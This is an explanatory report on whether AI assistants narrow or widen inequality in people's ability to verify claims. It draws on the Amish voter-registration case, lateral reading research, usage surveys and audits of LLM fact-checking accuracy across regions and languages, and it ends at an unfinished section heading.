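# Do AI Assistants Narrow or Widen Inequality in the Ability to Verify Claims?

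## What it takes to verify a claim, and how to measure a gap

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, that answer questions in ordinary language. Many people now use them to check things they have read or heard, such as a statistic in a post or a relative's home remedy. A person's verification ability is how reliably they can find out whether a claim is true, using whatever tools they have. The verification gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups, such as more and less educated people, who judge the same claims. An assistant open to everyone could narrow this gap by giving weaker checkers help they didn't have before, or widen it if stronger checkers use it more often, get better answers from it or catch more of its mistakes.

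### One claim, step by step

In October 2024, about two weeks before the US presidential election, posts on X and Instagram claimed that 180,000 Amish people had newly registered to vote in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. The Amish are a Protestant community whose churches have long discouraged voting, and Pennsylvania was a state that either candidate could win. The number was specific, the Instagram version credited an "Amish preacher", and nothing in the posts themselves showed that the story was false.

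To check a claim, a person must first notice that it needs checking, and this depends on what they already know. Lancaster County had about 366,000 registered voters, so the posts implied that nearly half of them were Amish newcomers. A reader with a rough sense of that total will question the number, and a reader without one will probably scroll on. Habit also affects whether people check. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people used a chatbot that was set to answer wrongly half the time, and they had free access to the web. Some always checked and others never did, and their prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, explained the choice better than the chatbot's answers did.

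The next step is to find evidence, and in this case a single population figure settled most of the matter. In *Claims about 180,000 Amish registered voters in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, are farfetched*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Gyamfi Asiedu (2024) turned to the Young Center, a research institute at Elizabethtown College that studies Amish life. The center counted about 93,000 Amish people in the state and 38,000 in the county, more than half of them under 18. If every eligible Amish adult in the county had registered, the total would have been about 17,000. Anyone can look up a population figure, but thinking to look for it is harder. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Althea* that verification is a reasoning problem as well as a retrieval problem, because people who have the relevant information in front of them often cannot tell which piece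 of it decides the question.

Source tracing means following a claim back to the document, image or person it came from. On Instagram, the 180,000 figure could be traced only to an unnamed preacher. No official count could have supported it, because Pennsylvania's registration form does not ask about religion. Pictures of Amish support for Donald Trump were easier to trace. Hnatiuk (2024), in *Video purporting to show 2024 Amish Trump supporters rally is from 2020*, ran a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, on a clip of buggies decked with Trump flags. The same footage had appeared online four years before. A parade photograph that circulated with a caption about 200,000 Amish people registering to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania came from Fredericksburg, Ohio, in 2020. According to Amish America's *“Plain Parade” Rallies Support For President In Amish Ohio*,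 Amish people appeared to be a minority of the paraders. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) later used the photograph as test material in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*.

A checker also had to weigh some evidence that favored the claim. Republicans were courting Amish voters that autumn with billboards, advertisements and door-to-door canvassing. WHYY's *Republicans seek votes among the Amish, who rarely cast them* also noted that Amish people in a handful of settlements, including Lancaster, do vote. Sources disagreed on whether the state had 92,000 or 93,000 Amish residents. The claim is still false, because the campaign could reach no more than 17,000 adults and the claimed number exceeds the state's entire Amish population by either count.

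The last step is to stop, with a degree of confidence that fits the evidence. In October 2024 a careful checker could be almost certain that the figure of 180,000 was false. Nobody could know yet whether more Amish people would vote than in 2020, because researchers have to match voter rolls against church directories by hand after the election. RealClearPennsylvania's *The True Story of Pennsylvania’s Amish Vote* (2026) later reported that 4,454 Amish people in the county were on the rolls and 2,568 voted, down from 2,940 in 2020. The posts had overstated registration about fortyfold, but a checker who had announced in October that Amish registration was not rising at all would also have been wrong, since it rose slightly, from 4,125.

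An assistant can do much of this work, such as looking up the population, searching for the image and setting out the conflicting reports. But a person usually has to notice that a claim needs checking and ask the assistant to check it.

### Lateral reading and SIFT

Good checkers differ from poor ones partly in technique. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people evaluate live websites while thinking aloud: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 undergraduates at Stanford, a highly selective university. In one task, participants compared an article by the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, with one by the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians would not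 choose between the two, and 60 percent of the students preferred the College.

The historians and students mostly read vertically, staying on the page and judging it by its logo, layout and references. The fact-checkers practised lateral reading: they left the page to see what other sources said about it and its claim. The fact-checkers left the splinter group's page after 32 seconds on average, while nine of the students never left it. A second task used a minimum-wage website that a public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries ran behind the name of a research institute. All ten fact-checkers traced it to the firm, compared with six historians and 40 percent of the students. The samples are small, and fact-checkers do this for a living, so the size of the difference would not carry over to the public. The historians' poor results are more telling, because they show that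 professional skill in reading sources critically did not protect them on the web.

Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, turned the fact-checkers' habits into a routine for students. The letters stand for its four moves:

- Stop, and ask whether you know the source and its reputation.
- Investigate the source before reading it.
- Find better coverage, if what matters is the claim and not the page that happened to carry it.
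- Trace claims, quotes and media back to their original context.

People often overlook the second use of "Stop", which is to pause again after wandering into side issues and recall the purpose of the search. Someone who only wants to repost a story may need to check no more than the publisher's reputation, while someone doing serious research may need to verify individual claims. In the Amish case, finding better coverage would have been enough for most readers. The project page *SIFT* describes the method as one of the two main ways that US universities teach information literacy, but notes that researchers do not know how long the training's effects last or whether students use it in everyday life.

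Outside such courses, people's ability to verify claims was generally low well before chatbots arrived. Digital Inquiry Group's *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* tested 3,446 American high school students on six evaluation tasks with a live internet connection, and the students struggled with all of them. One task showed a video that supposedly documented voter fraud in the 2016 Democratic primary. Only three students found its Russian source, as Breakstone (2025) reports, and two-thirds of the whole group could not tell advertisements from news stories. Adults do somewhat better than guessing. In early 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran its Truth Quest survey with nationally representative samples totalling 40,765 people in 21 countries. Participants judged 60 percent of the statements correctly, according to Swissinfo, with Finland, the United Kingdom and Norway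 scoring highest and Colombia and Brazil lowest.

### When searching makes things worse

Lateral reading begins with a search, so its value depends on what the search returns. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in five experiments in the United States, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In the first, they recruited 3,006 people to judge news articles less than 48 hours old and encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before answering. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the standard. Searching made people 19 percent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, an increase of 0.057 in probability.

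In another experiment, people judged an article, searched for information about it, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6 percent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false or misleading. The effect was about as large three to six months after publication, which suggests that the cause was not just a lack of debunking when the stories were new. It also appeared with articles about COVID-19, a topic that reliable outlets covered heavily.

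In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded the results Google returned, and searching raised belief in false articles by 0.107. The increase appeared among people for whom at least a tenth of the results came from unreliable news sites. People who saw only very reliable sites believed the false articles no more than the control group did. Aslett and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, which are topics or search terms for which a search engine has little credible material to return. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches containing that phrase, 63 percent returned at least one unreliable site, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did. When people pasted in an article's headline or web address, 77 percent of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches.

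People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search by pasting in the headline or web address, and they saw more unreliable results. Search is therefore open to everyone but serves its least skilled users worst. However, the researchers randomised who searched, not which results people saw, so the link between poor results and false belief is a correlation. The difference in search habits was also small: a difference of one standard deviation in digital literacy changed the chance of pasting in the headline or address by about three percentage points, and only about 9 percent of all searches were done this way.

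Belief in true articles also rose, by 0.072 in the first experiment and 0.15 in the fifth. This is why studies of misinformation often measure discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Subtracting the rise for false articles from the rise for true ones gives a gain in discernment of about 0.015 in the first experiment and 0.04 in the fifth, but a loss of 0.05 in the experiment where people judged the same article twice. These differences are rough and have not been tested for significance, but they suggest that searching mainly made people more likely to believe articles in general and did little to help them tell true from false.

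The opposite error, disbelieving true claims, is just as easy to mistake for progress. In a 2025 study, Pimentel, Richey and colleagues trained seventh and eighth graders to evaluate science news, and according to the summary in *SIFT*, some pupils became more sceptical of all news, including true stories. If discernment means the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe, someone who rejects everything has zero discernment despite scoring perfectly on false claims. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, accuracy equals one half plus half of discernment, so an accuracy of 0.60 corresponds to a discernment of only 0.20.

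### Two expectations about a shared tool

Social scientists asked whether new sources of information narrow or widen inequality long before search engines existed. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. According to this hypothesis, as more information from the mass media enters a society, people of higher socioeconomic status tend to acquire it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge between them grows. The gap can grow even if everyone learns, as long as the better educated learn faster.

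Tichenor and colleagues gave five reasons. Educated people read and understand better, already know more about the topic, and know more people to discuss it with. They also seek out and retain more of this kind of information. Finally, newspapers carried most science and public affairs news and were written for higher-status readers.

The best-known evidence from Tichenor and colleagues comes from polls that asked Americans whether people would reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share who thought so rose from under 20 percent to over 80 percent among the college-educated, but only to 38 percent among those with a grade-school education. They also used a newspaper strike as a natural experiment. In a town whose papers had been on strike for a week, college-educated residents outscored those with a high school education by 0.44 points on an 11-item test of current events. In a nearby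 town whose paper was still running, the difference was 1.08 points. But the two towns differed in other ways, and nobody had tested the residents before the strike, so Tichenor and colleagues called their interpretation tentative.

They also saw how the result might reverse. Television use was less closely tied to education than newspaper reading was, and they thought television might turn out to be a "knowledge leveler". An AI assistant could be one too, because it can explain a report in plain words and answer follow-up questions, which should weaken the advantage of skilled readers. And if everyone can rely on the same competent judgment, simple arithmetic implies that the people who judge worst alone have the most to gain. But several of the old reasons for a gap still apply. Prior knowledge helps a person notice a doubtful claim and phrase a useful question, and interest affects who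 bothers to ask.

### A simple model of the gap

A small formula shows what these expectations depend on. Let *h* be a person's unaided accuracy, the share of claims the person judges correctly with no assistant. Let *a* be the assistant's accuracy for that person, and *c* the share of claims on which the person asks the assistant and adopts its verdict. Assisted accuracy is the share of claims the person judges correctly while an assistant is available, and its expected value is

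A = (1 − c)h + c·a

People score *h* on the claims they handle alone and *a* on the rest. The same formula can be written A = h + c(a − h). The gain, c(a − h), is how often people rely on the assistant multiplied by how much better it is than they are.

The table uses an example in which a weaker group has an unaided accuracy of 0.60, about the average in the Truth Quest survey, and a stronger group has 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. The first row shows the groups without an assistant, and the other three show cases with one. Where the groups differ in *c* or *a*, the weaker group's value comes first.

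| Case | c | a | Weaker group | Stronger group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | – | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Equal use, equal answers | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.80 | 0.075 |
| Unequal use | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Unequal answers | 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.88 | 0.675 | 0.815 | 0.14 |

If both groups use the assistant equally often and get equally accurate answers, the gap shrinks by the share of claims they hand over, here one half, regardless of how accurate the assistant is. An assistant with an accuracy of only 0.70 would also halve the gap, but part of the narrowing would come from the stronger group's accuracy falling from 0.75 to 0.725. Because the gap can narrow without everyone gaining, studies need to report both groups' accuracy alongside it.

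Unequal use can cancel the levelling effect. An assistant with an accuracy of 0.85 adds 0.25 to the weaker group's accuracy on each claim they use it for, and 0.10 to the stronger group's. The gap therefore widens if the stronger group uses the assistant more than two and a half times as often as the weaker group. In the table, the stronger group uses it three times as often, so the gap grows slightly even though both groups improve.

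Answers may differ in quality because people phrase their questions differently, write in different languages or use different versions of a product. If a user pastes in the phrase "engineered famine", an assistant that searches the web could end up in the same data void as the Google users. When both groups rely on the assistant equally often, the gap widens only if the difference in answer quality exceeds the original gap of 0.15. In the table the difference is 0.13, so the gap narrows slightly. Yet the weaker group made 1.6 times as many errors as the stronger group without the assistant and makes about 1.76 times as many with it. Inequality therefore falls when measured by the difference in accuracy, which is how the verification gap is defined here, but rises when measured by the ratio of error rates.

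The formula leaves out people who can tell when the assistant is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting its verdict when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and overreliance means accepting a wrong verdict. Yazan and colleagues also measured underreliance, the rejection of correct answers. Suppose both groups consult an assistant on half of all claims and that its accuracy is 0.85. The weaker group accepts every verdict. The stronger group spots half of the wrong verdicts and judges those claims itself, with its usual accuracy of 0.75. It scores about 0.91 on the claims it brings to the assistant, better than the assistant alone. Its overall accuracy rises to 0.83, and the gap between the groups is 0.10 instead of 0.075. Experiments have begun to measure how far education brings this advantage in practice.

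The gain also depends on which claims people ask about, and the formula treats them as average. People gain more than it predicts if they ask mostly about claims they would otherwise get wrong, but they may gain less if they ask mostly about breaking news, where reliable material is scarce.

### The assisted gap and the unaided gap

The formula also leaves out change over time. It holds *h* fixed, but months of relying on an assistant could change what people can do alone, and experiments on the loss of unaided skill give reason to take that possibility seriously. There are therefore two gaps to track, one when people have the assistant (the assisted gap) and one when they don't (the unaided gap).

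The assisted and unaided gaps can move in opposite directions. Suppose two groups each hand half of their checking to an assistant and get equally good answers from it. After a year, the weaker group's unaided accuracy has fallen from 0.60 to 0.55, while the stronger group, which follows the assistant's reasoning and opens its sources, stays at 0.75. With the assistant, the groups now score 0.70 and 0.80. The assisted gap is 0.10, smaller than the initial unaided gap of 0.15, but the unaided gap has grown to 0.20. A study that tested people only with the assistant open would report a success. If the assistant instead taught the weaker group enough to raise its unaided accuracy to 0.65, both gaps would narrow.

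The unaided gap still matters for people who always have a phone, because noticing that a claim needs checking is an unaided skill, and so is much of the work of recognising a wrong answer. A person who loses these skills will ask an assistant less often or accept more of its errors, so their assisted accuracy will fall too.

Measuring unaided ability requires testing people without the assistant on claims it never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues distinguish learning that a particular claim is false from learning the procedure that exposed it. Applying that procedure to new claims is called transfer. To test for it, Churina and colleagues built a fact-checking system on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, took it away, and ten days later gave participants both claims they had seen before and new ones. The new claims are essential because repetition alone makes a statement seem truer, which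 can distort the results on old ones. For example, a person who learns from an assistant that 180,000 Amish people did not register to vote in Lancaster has corrected one belief. They would show transfer if they later saw a post about record turnout in another small community and thought to ask how many people live there.

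## Surveys of who asks assistants to check claims and who opens the sources

Whether assistants narrow the gap in people's ability to verify claims depends partly on who uses them to check claims, and most of the evidence on that comes from surveys. Few surveys ask about checking directly. More often they ask whether people use a chatbot at all or use one for news, and people who do either may never use it to check a claim.

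### Where people say they go to check a claim

For its 2025 Digital News Report, an annual international survey, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford asked people where they would usually go to check something important in the online news that they suspected was false. According to the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, 9 percent named an AI chatbot, 14 percent named social media, and 38 percent named a news source they trusted.

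The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* found that people aged 18 to 34 were much more likely than older people to name chatbots, social media and comments from other users as places to check a doubtful claim. But they named news media, official sources, search engines and fact-checkers about as often as older people did. Young people therefore seem to use chatbots in addition to these sources rather than in place of them.

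People with little formal education, 21 percent of the sample, were much less likely than highly educated people to name news media, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers. They more often said they didn't know where to go, and those who did name a source were more likely to name only one. The pattern for income was very similar. The Reuters Institute describes no such difference for chatbots, perhaps only because few people in any group named them.

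These answers are consistent with assistants either narrowing or widening the gap. An assistant could greatly help people who have nowhere to check a doubtful claim, but those who know only one place to look have nothing to compare its answer with.

### Age, interest in news and country

The 2026 edition of the Digital News Report surveyed 97,520 people in 48 markets, mostly countries. In the week before the survey, 10 percent had used a standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini for news, up from 7 percent a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1 percent called AI their main source of news. Weekly use of these chatbots for news was 17 percent among 18- to 24-year-olds and 5 percent in the oldest age group.

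Interest in news mattered almost as much as age. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) sorts people by how often they get news and how much it interests them. Among the heaviest consumers, whom it calls "news lovers", 18 percent used chatbots for news, compared with 7 percent of people who get news once a day. News lovers made up 22 percent of all respondents but 38 percent of those who used chatbots for news. They also read more outlets than other people and use search engines more.

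The knowledge-gap hypothesis of Tichenor and colleagues would predict roughly this, since people who already seek out information were the first to take up a new way of getting it. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the Digital News Report, explains in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that a person has to open the chatbot and type something in. Television, which Tichenor and colleagues thought might narrow the knowledge gap, required much less effort from its audience.

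Use also varied by country, from 4 percent in the United Kingdom to 12 percent in Greece and 14 percent in South Korea. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, while the survey found no increase in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. Use was higher in countries where more people trusted chatbots for news. Among individuals, 44 percent of users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. The survey can't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or the reverse.

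In 45 of the markets, the institute asked people who used chatbots for news what they did with them. The most common answer was asking follow-up questions (42 percent). The use closest to checking was asking the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source was (33 percent). This resembles the second move in Caulfield's SIFT routine, investigating the source, except that the chatbot does the investigating. Only a tenth of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so those who asked for a source to be assessed amount to about 3 percent of the public.

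Asking about reliability ranked higher among the uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People in such places have good reason to want an outside opinion on a news outlet. How much that opinion helps them depends on how much accurate information assistants have about local outlets.

### Income, education and access

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Of these adults, 49 percent used chatbots and 24 percent did so daily. Around four in ten used one to search for information, and 13 percent got news from one. The table gives the share of each group that used chatbots and the share that had never heard of them.

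| US adults | Use a chatbot | Have heard nothing about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 41% | 20% |
| Middle income | 49% | 10% |
| Upper income | 66% | 4% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 5% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 7% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 11% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 30% |

For a household of three, lower income means less than about $51,900 a year and upper income means more than about $155,600. The published tables do not break chatbot use down by education. The best available figures are second-hand. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, cites a 2025 Brookings Institution analysis in which 57 percent of US adults, and 67 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree, had used generative AI for personal purposes. A little over a third of US adults hold such a degree, so the share among adults without one would be about 51 percent.

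In the simple model's example, unequal use widened the gap only if the stronger group used the assistant more than 2.5 times as often as the weaker one. Upper-income Americans are 1.6 times as likely to use a chatbot as lower-income Americans, and graduates are about 1.3 times as likely to use generative AI as non-graduates. Both ratios are well below 2.5, so unequal adoption alone would not stop an assistant from narrowing the gap by income or education.

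News lovers are about 2.6 times as likely to use chatbots for news as people who get news once a day. The survey did not test whether news lovers are also better at checking claims. If they are, chatbots may be doing nothing to close the gap between these two groups.

All of these ratios compare how many people use an assistant, but the model depends on how often they rely on it, and the two can differ. Gottfried and colleagues found that men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots (50 and 47 percent), but 27 percent of men used them daily, compared with 20 percent of women. Overall use was nearly the same among Republicans (49 percent) and Democrats (50 percent), though this may not hold for a single assistant such as Grok.

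Half of US adults don't use chatbots, mostly by choice. Six in ten of these non-users called lack of interest a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. Fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use a chatbot as a major reason. Only 5 percent thought they were highly likely to start within a year. Cheaper access or a short course would therefore reach some of them, but probably not most.

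AI summaries in search engines reach some people who never open a chatbot. In a Pew survey, 60 percent of US adults said they read the summaries above search results, 30 percent said they did not, and 10 percent weren't sure. The summaries require no new habit because they appear in searches people already make. They could make help with checking claims more equal, although the share who read them also drops sharply among people aged 65 and over.

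People who use the same assistant may still get different help from it, because companies commonly reserve some models, or longer use of them, for paying subscribers. None of these surveys reports results separately for free and paid users. If richer people are more likely to pay, figures on who uses a chatbot understate the difference in help between richer and poorer people by an unknown amount.

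### Who opens the sources

AI assistants often include links in their answers, which users can open to trace a claim to its source or check whether the source supports it. The 2026 Digital News Report asked people in 27 markets how often they clicked through to original news sources. Four percent said they always or often did so from AI chatbots, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media.

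The 4 percent is a share of all respondents, including those who never use a chatbot for news, so it does not mean that 96 percent of chatbot users ignore the sources. Only 9 percent of respondents in those markets use a chatbot for news. Among them, the institute puts the share at 42 percent, close to the 44 percent for people who use search engines for news and above the 36 percent for social media. Among chatbot users, the share ranged from 26 percent in Denmark to 56 percent in South Korea.

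Among people who clicked, wanting more detail was the most common reason on every platform, given by 51 percent of chatbot users, 59 percent of search users and 60 percent of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source. As a group, they are unusually interested in news, so people who start using chatbots later may click less.

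People may also click less often than they say. The Reuters Institute warns that survey respondents may not remember what they did, or may give the answer that makes them look careful.

The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults who let researchers track the pages they visited in March 2025. The researchers reran the participants' Google searches to see which ones produced an AI summary, and 12,593 of 68,879 did. Users clicked a link inside the summary on 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

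The 1 percent is a share of page visits and concerns Google's summaries, while the 42 percent is a share of people and concerns chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) offers a closer comparison, because it surveyed people in six countries about AI answers in search engines. A third said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28 percent said they rarely or never did. Assuming all users saw equally many summaries, they would have clicked a source on about 17 percent of pages even if "consistently" meant only half the time and everyone else never clicked. That is far above the 1 percent that Pew recorded.

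Exaggeration probably explains some of this difference, but not necessarily all of it. Pew counted every kind of search, including trivial ones that need no source, while people answering a survey may think of the occasions when the answer mattered. The records also have gaps, because the researchers repeated the searches in April, when Google may have returned different summaries, and collected at most three of the links in each.

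The records also do not prove that summaries cause people to click less. Google showed a summary for 53 percent of searches with ten or more words but only 8 percent of those with one or two, and for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word. A person who types a full question may want a short answer and be less likely to click anyway. Clicking less can even protect people if the summary is right and the pages below it are wrong. Pew's figures pool all users, so they do not show whether more educated people open the sources more often.

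### How users say they verify answers

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults about ways to check an assistant besides opening a link. The survey, conducted through the polling company YouGov in May 2025, accompanied an experiment on confidence labels and source icons. All respondents used at least one of nine listed AI systems, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, at least once a month. Four of the paper's six authors were working at Meta, which makes one of the nine systems.

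Most respondents (94.7 percent) said they verified answers sometimes but not always, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The middle group is not very informative because it combines people who check one answer a month with people who check nine in ten. The verification steps on the questionnaire also included talking to a friend or relative, which can be a very light check.

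Respondents most often checked by looking up more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot provided, and seeing what other people had said about the topic online. Few compared several chatbots or asked one how confident it was. The most common reasons for checking were to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5 percent) and to confirm them before passing them on (52.2 percent), while 38.9 percent said they checked when the subject was important or the stakes were high.

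Respondents also rated statements about checking on a five-point scale. "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" averaged 3.41, slightly above the midpoint. Assuming that answers are accurate unless proven otherwise averaged 3.10, and not checking unless an answer seems obviously false averaged 3.12. People who check only obviously false answers will miss errors that sound plausible. Warren and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight users, and one described clicking on sources but skipping the checking when in a rush.

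About 45 percent of respondents were quite or extremely confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, and fewer than 5 percent were not confident at all. Four in five had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous month. But the survey didn't test respondents' ability, so it can't show whether their confidence was justified or how many errors they missed.

The same problem affects the one survey result that directly addresses whether education helps people catch an assistant's mistakes. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans who get news from chatbots how often they saw news there they thought was inaccurate. Among adults under 30, 59 percent said at least sometimes, compared with 36 percent of those aged 65 and over, but answers did not differ much by education. More educated users may be no better at spotting errors, or they may spot more real errors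 while less educated users wrongly reject more true reports, which would produce similar totals.

A habit of checking does not guarantee good results either. The most common step in the YouGov survey was looking for more information online, which made people more likely to believe false articles in experiments by Aslett and colleagues.

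## Tests of whether assistants answer equally well for everyone

Even if everyone used an assistant equally often, it could widen the verification gap by giving some people worse answers. The simple model represents the assistant's accuracy for a particular person as *a*. Researchers estimate *a* with audits, in which they ask a model about claims whose truth is already known and compare its accuracy when they change one thing, such as the region a claim comes from, the language of the question, or what they tell the model about the person asking. When they change only the language or the description of the user, the claim stays the same, so the cause of any difference in accuracy is fairly clear. The cause is less clear when they change the region, because a claim about Kenya and a claim about Canada are different claims.

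Audits also count refusals. Many published accuracy figures count both refusals and wrong verdicts as failures, but a wrong verdict can make people less accurate than they would be on their own, while a refusal leaves their accuracy unchanged.

### Claims from different regions

In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) tested three large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind AI assistants, on 600 statements from the news. There were 100 statements from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. The false ones came from fact-checks by the news agency AFP, and the true ones from prominent outlets in each region. The researchers grouped North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South, though they acknowledge that Asia-Pacific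 includes countries from both groups.

Between October 2024 and January 2025, each model was asked to answer "true", "false" or "unclear" in three set-ups. In the first, the model saw only the statement. In the second, it worked as an agent, choosing which Wikipedia pages to look up before answering. In the third, it received the article that settled the matter, to simulate a perfect retrieval system. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the Global North first.

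| Model | Statement only | Wikipedia agent | Correct article supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7 / 55.3 | 42.3 / 23.3 | 99.7 / 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 / 77.7 | 63.0 / 34.0 | 99.0 / 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89.0 / 75.3 | 88.3 / 72.0 | 99.7 / 98.3 |

When given only the statement, the models did 14 to 19 percentage points better on claims from the North. They did worst on African claims, of which GPT-4o answered 43 percent correctly. In the simple model's example, if use were equal, a 14-point difference would narrow the gap very slightly and a 19-point difference would widen it. This assumes that people ask only about their own region. Someone in Nairobi who also asks about American politics or English football would get better answers overall than the African figure suggests.

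Coelho and colleagues counted "unclear" as a wrong answer, which explains most of the large apparent drop in two models' accuracy when they had access to Wikipedia. GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 396 of the 600 statements with Wikipedia, up from 184 without it. When it gave a definite verdict, it was right 97 percent of the time with Wikipedia and 94 percent without. Claude's definite verdicts were right 92 percent of the time either way. Wikipedia therefore made both models answer "unclear" more often without making their definite verdicts less accurate. The published counts of "unclear" answers combine all the regions, so some of the difference between North and South may come from "unclear" answers rather than wrong verdicts.

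Llama 3.3 had the opposite weakness. It almost never answered "unclear", and its overall accuracy was 82 percent when given only the statement, but it called 89 of the 300 false statements true. Claude did this with 36 and GPT-4o with 21. Llama would mislead someone who uses an assistant mainly to check rumours more often than GPT-4o would, even though Llama's overall accuracy was 17 points higher.

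When the models had the right article, the regional difference almost disappeared. They could draw the right conclusion from a report on an African claim about as well as from one on an American claim, so the difference came mainly from what they knew or could find. In real use, though, someone must have written the article and the system must find it.

### Languages, small models and misplaced confidence

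An assistant can judge the same claim differently depending on the language it is written in. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 claims in their original languages and in English translation. The models often judged the translated versions more accurately, even when the claim was about a non-English-speaking country and the models retrieved mostly non-English material. With those models, bilingual users who switched to English could get better answers than people who spoke only Tamil or Amharic.

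In a much larger test two years later, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025, *Scaling Truth*) compared nine models' verdicts on 5,000 claims in 47 languages with those of 174 fact-checking organisations. Some of the claims had appeared after the models' training ended, and the prompts imitated both ordinary users and professionals. Smaller models were less accurate than larger ones but more confident. Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability.

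Small models are cheaper to run, so free services and inexpensive phones are most likely to offer them. If poorer users get these models more often, they will receive more wrong answers and fewer warnings that an answer may be wrong. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), another multilingual comparison, found a similar trade-off. The small model Llama 3.1 8B declined to judge about 10 percent of claims, less often than larger models did, but its accuracy was only 63 percent. The models tested also did worse in languages with little text in the training data.

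Even large models can be poor at judging which of their answers are correct. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) asked five large models released by Chinese companies to state how confident they were in their answers to medical questions. It then measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On specialist questions, where the models answered between 31 and 58 percent correctly, four of the five scored between 0.41 and 0.54. The best, Qwen3.7-Plus, reached 0.61. These models' stated confidence would have given a patient with an unusual condition little help in deciding which answers to check.

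On easier medical questions, the five models answered 87 to 96 percent correctly. For three of them, confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right than it was on harder questions, but for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 it was still close to useless. These confidence results are unstable because each set had only 200 questions, so a model that got 96 percent right made only eight errors.

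Earlier work reviewed in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found that models' confidence is less reliable in languages that have little training data or differ greatly from English. This could affect even users who never see a confidence score. To save money, a service can send each question to a small model first and pass it to a larger one only if the small model's confidence is low. A small model that is overconfident in a less common language would then answer questions that should have gone to the larger one.

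One large study found no difference between languages. In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, the assistants misrepresented the news 45 percent of the time regardless of language or territory, counting every answer with at least one significant problem. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 31 percent of answers had sourcing problems, 20 percent contained factual inaccuracies and 14 percent lacked context.

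The broadcasters' result is compatible with the others. Their journalists asked about current news in 14 languages, each with a public broadcaster and therefore at least one professional newsroom whose reports an assistant can find. That is a more favorable sample than 47 languages that include less common ones. Coelho and colleagues likewise found that regional differences nearly vanished once the models had a good article to read.

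### Telling the model who is asking

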